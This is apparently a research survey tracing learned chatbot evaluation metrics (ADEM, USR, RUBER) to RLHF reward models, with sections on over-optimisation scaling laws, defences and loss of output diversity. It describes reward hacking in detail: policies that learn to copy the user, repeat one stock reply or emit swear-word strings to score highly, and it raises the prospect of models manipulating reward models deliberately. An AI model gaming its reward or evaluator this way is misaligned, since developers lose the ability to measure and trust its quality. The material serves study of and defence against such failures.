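Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) introduced RUBER, a metric that needs no human ratings, which are expensive to collect. One part of RUBER uses word vectors to compare the reply with a reference reply. The other part is a neural network that scores how well the reply fits the message before it. The researchers trained this network by showing it each message with its real reply and with a random one, and penalising it unless the real reply scored higher by a set margin. RUBER then combines the two scores, for example by averaging them.

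The random reply has the same role as the losing reply in a reward model's training data, except that no person has judged it. Because random replies are usually off topic, a network can learn to reject them without learning to tell a good relevant reply from a poor one. It can do this by relying on repeated words, for instance, as the ConvAI2 models did.

USR, by Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), also works without a reference reply. It builds on RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. USR uses how easily RoBERTa can predict a reply's words as a sign of whether the reply is natural and understandable. Other versions of RoBERTa, trained to tell real replies from random ones, indicate whether the reply suits the conversation and uses the facts supplied. USR uses human ratings only at the end, to fit a regression that weights these scores to give an overall one, much as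 PARADISE did.

### Rating whole conversations

Amazon had far more ratings than any university. In *Conversational AI* (2018), Ram, Prasad and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 Alexa Prize conversations to predict the user's one-to-five rating from features of individual turns and of the whole conversation.

Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings, and its typical error (root mean square) was 1.3 points. If users had spread their ratings evenly from one to five, always guessing three would have given an error of 1.4. Ram and colleagues call the results promising, but Amazon did not use the model to judge the competition. Much of the error may have come from the ratings themselves, since Liang and colleagues' experts often disagreed with Alexa users.

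Some of the competing teams also used ratings to choose their chatbots' replies. Alana's developers, including Cercas Curry and Rieser, trained a ranker on users' ratings to help pick the best of several candidate replies. MILABot's developers used reinforcement learning to train their chatbot to choose replies, based on ratings of whole conversations. By 2017, dialogue researchers were already training systems on human ratings, though these systems chose among replies that other components had produced.

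### Where reward models came from

The reward models used in RLHF come mainly from preference-based reinforcement learning, although these models look like descendants of ADEM. That line of research mostly concerned robots and games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily define. Labellers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula while training the policy on its scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

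In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used 5,000 human choices to teach it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. OpenAI's larger summary project followed a year later.

None of the three papers cites PARADISE or ADEM. Christiano and colleagues trace their approach to earlier work on learning from rankings and preferences, only a little of which concerned dialogue. Stiennon and colleagues credit theirs to learning to rank, a technique for ordering search results. The methods therefore resemble learned dialogue metrics largely because researchers in two fields found similar answers to a similar problem.

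Early work on reward models had some links to chatbot research. The KL penalty came from Jaques and colleagues' dialogue work, and Stiennon and colleagues cite ACUTE-Eval in support of collecting comparisons instead of Likert ratings. Both OpenAI papers also cite a 2019 project by Sanghyun Yi and colleagues, several of them from the Alexa Prize team, that trained a chatbot with automatic conversation evaluators. Ryan Lowe, the first author of the ADEM paper, co-wrote the summary paper with Stiennon.

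### A learned metric beside a reward model

| | ADEM | Reward model for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Conversation, reply and human reference | Post and summary |
| Labels | 4,104 ratings from 1 to 5 | 64,832 choices between two summaries |
| What training adjusts | 5,000 weights on top of a fixed encoder | A whole language model, up to 6.7 billion weights in the main experiments |
| Loss | Squared distance from the rating | Negative log-probability of the human choice |
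| Use | Comparing finished chatbots | Training a policy |

A reward model has to work without a reference reply because a policy in training writes replies to prompts that nobody has answered. Lowe and colleagues considered the reference a major advantage, since comparing a reply with a known good one is easier than judging it from the conversation alone.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but gave up on these ratings. Careful labellers used different parts of the scale, and when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless one could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Labellers also shifted their standards as the policy changed, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Comparisons avoid this last problem because the labeller judges both texts at the same time. They also suit a loss that depends only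 on differences between the reward model's scores. Christiano and colleagues found that learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on simulated robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.43 corresponds to ranking two random replies correctly about 64% of the time, and 0.14 to about 55%. On news articles, a kind of text absent from its training data, the larger summary reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but this reward model clearly handled unfamiliar material better than ADEM did, probably because it started from a much more capable language model. Doubling the number of labels raised its accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling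 the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

ADEM's weakness on unseen chatbots is more serious for a reward model. A developer who evaluates a new chatbot with ADEM meets the problem once, but a policy in training changes slightly with every update, so its reward model is always scoring a slightly unfamiliar system. Researchers have tried to fix this by collecting new labels on the policy's output as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, one policy for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting labels throughout training made no difference to the style tasks but produced better summaries.

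Collecting new labels brings back some of the cost that a learned metric was supposed to save. It also made it harder for Ziegler and colleagues to control quality, because a poor labeller's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches, checking them and retraining the reward model between rounds. Even then, when both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, the reward model picked the one people preferred only 62% of the time.

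## Does agreement with human raters make a learned score safe to optimise?

ADEM predicted human ratings better than any word-overlap metric had, and later learned metrics agreed with people even more closely. But when researchers trained chatbots to score well on such metrics, the chatbots learned to copy the user or give one stock answer to everything. The metrics had agreed with human raters on replies written by people and existing chatbots, but training soon produced other kinds of replies.

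### Fooling ADEM

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested the metric on cases where the right answer was obvious. The researchers used short Twitter conversations in which each final reply had an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 from human annotators. ADEM gave these replies a mean score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. The researchers then altered or replaced the replies and scored them again.

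| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| The conversation repeated back | 3.03 | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the word order of replies left ADEM's mean score unchanged, but many individual scores must have changed, because the scores of the reversed replies had a rank correlation of only 0.49 with those of the originals. Scores were about as likely to rise as to fall, so the unchanged mean does not show that ADEM was unaffected by word order.

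The clustering around 2.75 is not necessarily a fault either. A metric whose scores all fell between 2.7 and 2.8 could still rank replies perfectly, and its Spearman correlation with human ratings would then be 1. Scoring a stock greeting above a good human reply 87% of the time, however, is a ranking error.

Sai and colleagues also attacked ADEM using its internal weights. For each conversation, they worked backwards from the score to find a reply vector that ADEM would rate between 4.6 and 4.9. They then searched 470,000 tweets for replies with similar vectors. The best matches had an average ADEM score of 3.62, and an exhaustive search of the collection raised this to 3.93. Human annotators gave the replies ADEM scored highest an average of 1.9. When someone mentioned getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply hoping it would clear up soon and 3.9 to one offering an autographed copy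 of something.

The researchers blame ADEM's formula. Once the conversation and the reference are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the reply's vector. A reply whose vector lies halfway between those of two good replies must get a score halfway between theirs, even if it is nonsense. The researchers suggest a non-linear model might do better, but several later metrics failed even though they used large neural networks that are not linear in this way.

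### Training a chatbot against a metric

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find attacks instead of designing them as Sai and colleagues did. They trained Facebook's BlenderBot with a metric's score as its only reward and no penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. They tested six metric variants, none of which needs a reference reply: three versions of USR, two other learned metrics called ATT and MAUDE, and the probability that BlenderBot's own language model assigned to the reply.

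The researchers trained on three sets of conversations, which made 18 combinations of metric and data. Each run lasted 7,500 updates. They repeated each run ten times and kept the one with the highest score.

All 18 combinations ended in one of three strategies. In 13, the chatbot gave the same reply whatever the other person had said. In three, it copied the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I". In the other two, it used a template with a gap for words from the conversation. In 15 of the 18 cases, the metric scored the chatbot's replies above human ones. The table gives examples.

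| Metric and conversations | What the chatbot learned | Its score | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, daily life | "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| USR (real or random reply), daily life | Copying earlier messages | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| USR (missing words), emotional situations | A fixed reply about not knowing what to do | 0.912 | 0.384 |
| ATT, getting to know a stranger | Exclamation marks, digits and swear words | 0.813 | 0.002 |
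| USR (combined), daily life | A template about not being sure | 7.09 | 7.90 |

In the last row, the combined version of USR seems to have resisted exploitation, because the template scored below human replies. But the researchers also scored plain copies of the conversation, which no policy had written. The combined USR gave these 8.9 to 9.6 on the three datasets, compared with 7.5 to 7.9 for human replies. The metric had a serious weakness that reinforcement learning had not found. A reward model that isn't exploited in one training run may likewise have weaknesses that the run didn't expose.

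Deriu and colleagues say they selected USR, ATT and MAUDE because they correlated well with human judgment, but their own data clearly support this only for two versions of USR. Crowdworkers rated 2,000 replies from people and several chatbots. The combined USR and the version that distinguishes real from random replies had correlations with these ratings between 0.52 and 0.61. The other four metrics had correlations from −0.10 to 0.45, so it is less surprising that optimising them produced nonsense. The two better metrics are therefore the ones that test whether agreement with raters makes a score safe to optimise, and both rated copying about as highly as human replies or higher.

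### Why the correlations gave no warning

Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a reply plus random noise, and that both follow bell curves. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.6, then on average 36% (0.6 squared) of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies would yield a reply about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, compared with 3.2 for a perfect metric. That is still a large improvement, and more selection would always help, so ordinary noise can't explain a chatbot that gets worse.

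The explanation must involve replies that were missing from the sample. If none of the rated replies copies the conversation, how the metric scores copying has no effect on its correlation with human ratings. One or two such replies among several hundred would barely change the correlation. But training makes high-scoring replies more frequent, so an error that is rare in the sample can become the policy's usual behaviour.

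Copying was easy to miss because of how researchers built the metrics. One part of USR learned only to tell real replies from random ones, and a copy of the conversation is always on topic, unlike most random replies. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the small language model that judged replies had also passed a correlation test before a policy learned to exploit it.

Researchers call these two proxy failures regressional Goodhart, where part of a gain is lost to noise, and extremal Goodhart, where optimisation reaches a range in which the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds.

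### The over-optimisation curve

Deriu and colleagues looked at the results at the end of training. Finding out when training starts to do harm requires measuring true quality throughout, which would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The OpenAI researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

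They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it gives these values:

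| d | KL | Replies to choose from (n) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, the first six replies provide three quarters of the possible benefit, and the benefit falls back to zero only at 24 million replies, far more than anyone would generate. Best-of-n is therefore a fairly gentle way to use a flawed reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

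For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The curve for reinforcement learning also rises and falls, but the values of d are not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When plotted against proxy score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

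Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so policies could gain more before the decline. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise any faster than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same KL.

All of this describes the gap between a proxy and the gold model. It leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want, including cases where human labellers are fooled, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

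### What later work has changed

The curve for reinforcement learning also applied without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies' answers, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall more than the exact formula.

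Gao and colleagues had not found a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may use a KL budget of K, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With a small KL budget, the policy cannot use everything the reward model has learned. Once the policy has used all the reliable information, increasing the budget further risks over-optimisation. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In this simple form of the law, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons justifies a 25% larger KL budget and raises the best possible gain by only 12%.

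The law is based on the idea that choosing a reply resembles picking the largest of many random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, and the expected maximum of 2M draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2M.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the law explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and the plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them, but the square root fit the two larger proxies better. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

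Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of sampled replies instead of training a policy. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model as the gold standard, so neither study shows where the peak is when people judge the replies.

### Benchmarks and training results

Developers can't train a policy with every candidate reward model, so they need a less compute-intensive way to choose. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), measures pairwise accuracy on prompts that cover chat, reasoning and safety. Does a high score there lead to a better chatbot?

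Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with human votes. They used each of nine popular reward models to pick better and worse replies from the same pool, which held 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models' replies without knowing which model wrote which, and cast 12,190 votes.

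The best copy scored 1,216 on the Arena's scale and the original model scored 1,178, which means the copy would win about 55% of direct comparisons between them. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy.

Scores on RewardBench were negatively correlated with these outcomes. Frick and colleagues also tested measures computed on 16,038 earlier human votes, and found that pairwise accuracy predicted the outcomes best. The rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of 20 chatbots and the human ordering barely predicted them.

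Dialogue researchers often defended metrics such as ADEM with system-level correlations of this kind, but training depends on distinguishing between two replies from the same chatbot to the same prompt.

A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts also predicted the outcome better than its average score over all categories. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This fits what happened to the dialogue metrics, but the figures are uncertain. The benchmark's headline correlation with the training results was 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably came out ahead partly by luck. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, so the experiment put less pressure on the reward models than reinforcement learning would.

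*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined far more reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models typically score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies to questions from several standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average results on these tests correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87.

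The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO, as Gao and colleagues had. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to roughly 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3, a model based on Llama 3.1. Reward models built from Tulu worked well with it, while those built from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve it, although both families come from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the finished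 model.

The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which limits what this experiment can show about over-optimisation. A reward model that improved its policy to a good peak and then made it worse would look the same as one that stayed reliable. The plateau shows that many reward models can get a policy to a similar peak, but not how long the policy would stay there.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

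A reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still train a policy poorly. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Noam Razin and colleagues found that training results also depend on how widely the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own replies to the same prompt.

The reason is visible in the simplest case. Suppose a policy chooses reply A with probability p and reply B otherwise, and one adjustable number θ sets p = sigmoid(θ). The average reward is p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B), and its slope as θ changes is

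p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B))

Reinforcement learning follows this slope. If p is 0.5 and A scores 1 point more than B, the slope is 0.25. If A scores 0.01 more, the slope is 0.0025 and learning is 100 times slower, even though the ranking is equally correct. A KL penalty makes the problem worse. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 22,000 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

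A developer could multiply all the scores by 100, but that would magnify the errors too. The spread of scores also depends on which replies the policy writes. A reward model might clearly separate good replies from terrible ones but give nearly equal scores to everything a competent policy produces. This is another reason a single benchmark score isn't enough to predict how well a reward model will work with a particular policy.

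ADEM would have rewarded a stock reply more than human-quality writing. In Sai and colleagues' tests, its mean score was 2.64 for the replies of a barely trained chatbot and 2.75 for good human replies. A policy that started at the chatbot's level and learned to write like a person would thus have gained about 0.11 points. If it had instead learned to always answer "fantastic! how are you?", it would have gained 0.54, about five times as much. The narrow spread between bad and good replies would have slowed real improvement without preventing the policy from exploiting the metric.

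However, more spread is not always better. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, and a reward model that scores one much higher than the other will train the policy to repeat it. RewardBench 2 includes 102 such questions. A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and leaves a wider gap between the two groups than within the correct group.

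### Limiting how far the policy moves

The most common defence is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the policy's true quality was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

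Stopping early is useful only if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy score can't show this, because it keeps rising after the peak. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests how the limit should change with the amount of data, but the developer still needs an independent check, such as new human judgments of the policy's current replies, to find the right starting point.

A KL limit also works better against some tricks than others. If a model collapses onto a single reply, its KL from the starting model is −log q, where q is the starting model's probability of giving that reply. Suppose the starting model gives a friendly stock question a probability of 1 in 10,000. Using it every time produces a KL of 9.2, which a β of 0.1 turns into a penalty of 0.92 points. Always using a string of 30 symbols, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, produces a KL of 207 and a penalty of 20.7 points. The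 penalty would almost certainly have stopped the chatbot that learned to shout swear words at ATT, but it would have been much less effective against the ones that learned a plausible all-purpose reply.

### Combining several reward models

In an ensemble, developers train several reward models and give the policy their average score, their lowest score, or an average that is reduced when the models disagree. Disagreement is a useful sign that a reply is unlike anything in the training data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, lists ensembles among the practical remedies for over-optimisation, citing work from 2023 and 2024. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

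Deriu and colleagues' results show how an ensemble can fail. The combined USR is in effect a small ensemble, since it merges the scores of the other two versions. Both versions gave high scores for copying the conversation, so combining them did not help. An ensemble protects against a mistake only if some of its members do not make it, and reward models built from similar language models and trained on the same data are likely to share many mistakes.

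Adding a very different metric to the group also has a drawback. Of the six metrics, only ATT consistently gave copied replies low scores. But it also gave human replies on DailyDialog an average of 0.0006 out of 1, so a policy rewarded by the lowest score in the group would have learned almost nothing from good replies.

### Retraining on new replies

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on the policy's latest replies. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

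β · d · log k

With β = 0.25 and d = 10, two stages add 1.7 points to a score of 4.2, and four stages add 3.5. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount but requires twice as many rounds of labelling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns. But Gao and colleagues calculated this result and did not test it by experiment. Their calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good for its stage as the first was. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues got mixed results, with a benefit for summaries and none for style.

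Chatbot researchers had tried an extreme version of this defence. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a chatbot on film subtitles and rewarded it for fooling a discriminator, a second network that estimated whether a person had written the reply. For each update to the chatbot, they updated the discriminator five times on the chatbot's latest replies. A trick that fooled the discriminator would soon stop working, and the method needed no human labels.

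At first the training was unstable, and the chatbot's perplexity on human replies rose sharply within a few hours. Once the chatbot's replies got bad, the discriminator rejected all of them, and the chatbot couldn't learn what would be better from a reward that was always low. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ordinary training on human replies. Judges then preferred the new chatbot's single replies to those of an earlier system in 62% of cases and the earlier system's in 18%. For simulated conversations of three turns, the figures were 72% and 10%.

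The experiment shows that a constantly updated reward can improve a chatbot, but not how much the updating contributed, because it included no comparison with a fixed discriminator. It also rewarded the chatbot for sounding human, which is easier to label automatically than being helpful or correct, so somebody still has to judge an assistant's new replies.

### Training on known tricks

In adversarial training, developers can look for a learned score's weaknesses before optimising a policy against it, and add the offending replies to the training data as bad examples. ATT, presented as an adversarially learned Turing test, resisted the copying that fooled the other metrics. But on two of the three datasets, it scored strings of punctuation and swear words hundreds of times higher than human replies. Training a metric to reject one kind of bad reply leaves many other kinds that it may still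 score highly.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to list the tricks. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal description of a reply into two parts, and only the first can affect the score. A second small network learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while training alters the description to make those predictions fail. The researchers intend the first part to hold what people care about and the second to hold irrelevant features such as length or flattery. They report more accurate reward models and better policies on mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

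It isn't clear why training would produce this split. If labellers tended to choose longer replies, length helps to predict their choices, so the training objective favours putting length in the first part, where it affects the score, and removing it from the second. The method can discard information unrelated to the labels, but it can't use the labels alone to identify which of their patterns are mistakes.

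Using a more capable judge does not fully solve the problem either. The 2026 survey of reward hacking reports that language-model judges that reason better are not necessarily more robust when their verdicts are used as the reward.

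## Do reward models bring back bland replies?

Several of the chatbots that Deriu and colleagues trained against learned metrics ended up giving the same reply to everything. Neural chatbots had a similar problem years earlier, before anyone trained them on a metric, with "I don't know" as their usual reply.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. When they asked its name, it ranked "I don't know" first among its possible answers, well above "My name is Robert", although only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contain "I don't know". Four stock phrases, among them "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies.

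### Why likelihood favours "I don't know"

Such a chatbot learned to give high probability to the replies in its training data, and then returned the most probable reply it could find. Suppose 2% of people answer "I don't know" when asked their name, and the other 98% are split evenly among 100 names. Each name then has a probability of 0.98%, so "I don't know" is the most probable reply, even though only 2% of people give it.

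"I don't know" also fits nearly any question, so it is a safe choice when the model gets little information from the message. Li and colleagues noticed that their chatbot handled simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but resorted to stock phrases as the messages became more complicated. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) describes such replies as an average of the training data.

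Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply with the highest value of

score = log p(reply | context) − λ log p(reply)

The second term lowers the score of replies that are common regardless of context, and λ controls the size of this penalty. When λ is 1, the score measures how much more likely the message makes the reply, a quantity related to mutual information.

In answer to "What is your name?", the chatbot gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.91 and "My name is Robert" −1.55. Suppose that without any message the averages would be −1.2 and −3.0. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

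"I don't know": −0.91 + 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.31

"My name is Robert": −1.55 + 0.5 × 3.0 = −0.05

Robert now wins, but the penalty applies to all common wording, including ordinary grammar, and some replies came out ungrammatical. The researchers therefore penalized only the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

They also tried having the chatbot list many candidate replies, then choosing among them with the help of a second model trained to guess the message from the reply. "I don't know" does badly because it could follow almost any message. This method works only if the list contains a better reply. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), a review, describes several later attempts to make such lists more varied.

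To measure variety, Li and colleagues counted the different n-grams in all of a chatbot's replies and divided by the total number of words. Researchers now call this ratio distinct-n. Ten replies of "I don't know" contain 30 words but only three different ones, so their distinct-1 is 0.1.

| Method | Subtitles, distinct-1 | Subtitles, distinct-2 | Twitter, distinct-1 | Twitter, distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
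| Most probable reply | 0.0056 | 0.0136 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Penalty on common replies | 0.0184 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Choice by guessing the message | 0.0103 | 0.0303 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Older system based on translation | – | – | 0.098 | 0.351 |

More varied wording does not always mean better replies. The older system scored highest on distinct-n, but human judges clearly preferred the replies chosen by how well the message could be guessed from them. The judges also preferred those replies to the most probable ones, by a smaller margin, though the researchers had told them to favour replies specific to the message. Some of the new replies made little sense. For example, the chatbot with the penalty answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

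### Raters who accept anything that fits

A better objective does not help if raters are content with generic replies. Lowe and colleagues, who built ADEM, wrote that people tend to rate short replies higher because these are often generic and so more likely to suit the conversation. (They report a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating, but their claim requires a negative correlation.) A metric trained on such ratings can learn to accept generic replies too. Lowe and colleagues rebalanced ADEM's training data so that the metric could not use length to predict the rating, but a reply could still score highly for being generic. Google's SSA addressed this problem by having raters judge separately whether each reply was specific.

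Preference data mostly avoid rewarding bland replies, because labellers compare two replies side by side. "I don't know" may look acceptable alone, but it will usually lose to a reply that answers the question. A reward model trained on these comparisons is therefore unlikely to favour empty replies, though it may still favour the most conventional of several informative ones.

### What happens to variety during training

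In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons from OpenAI's summary project. One model learned only to imitate human summaries, while another was then also trained with RLHF. Each wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers measured variety of wording with a length-corrected form of distinct-n, and variety of meaning with a network that maps summaries with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

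RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning, but only slightly reduced the variety between summaries of different posts. So the model's summaries still depended on the post. A chatbot that always says "I don't know", by contrast, would show no variety on either measure. Kirk and colleagues found no clear change in how often summaries contradicted one another.

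The researchers expected a stronger KL penalty to preserve variety by keeping the policy near its more varied starting point, but the summaries got worse and even less varied. Early tests on general instructions showed no clear loss of variety. The researchers attributed this partly to using measures designed for short texts.

Preference training is not the only stage that reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. It compared 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the untrained model's variety.

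| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | DPO on preferences | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | – | 93% |

Imitation training reduced variety more than preference training did in both versions that went through both stages. Think learned from the worked answers of only two other models, while Instruct had several sources. The comparison between Think and Instruct is imperfect, because the developers built Instruct on top of Think, which had already lost variety, and Instruct then regained some.

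Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar pattern in very short stories by two other families of 7-billion-parameter models. They used a language model from each family to measure how surprising the other family's stories were per token. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the untrained model's in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other. Nearly all of that drop came with imitation training, before any training on preferences.

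Distinct-n detected the stock phrases of 2015, but it can miss this kind of narrowing. On story prompts, the Think model's score on a length-corrected version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, because the model was telling much the same story in different words.

### Typicality bias

Preferences can reduce variety even if the reward model predicts them perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this taste enters the preference data. They call it typicality bias, and write the reward as

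r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

plus some noise. Here r_true is the real quality of reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical the reply is, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable reply tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from another large model, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

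However, if the more typical of two equally correct replies was also clearer or better organised, part of α reflects real quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that preference pairs often mix several unstated criteria, so this is hard to rule out.

The effect on training follows from the ideal policy for RLHF, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β). The bias adds α log π_ref to the reward, and e^((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β. So

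π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

Suppose that two answers are equally good and the starting model gives them 60% and 40% of the time. Without typicality bias, the ideal policy keeps those proportions. If α/β is 4, the exponent is 5, and the first answer's share becomes

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.010) = 88%

As α/β grows, the policy gets closer to always giving the starting model's most probable answer. The chatbots of 2015 also searched for the most probable reply, but the results differ because a modern language model's most probable answer to a question is usually competent and conventional.

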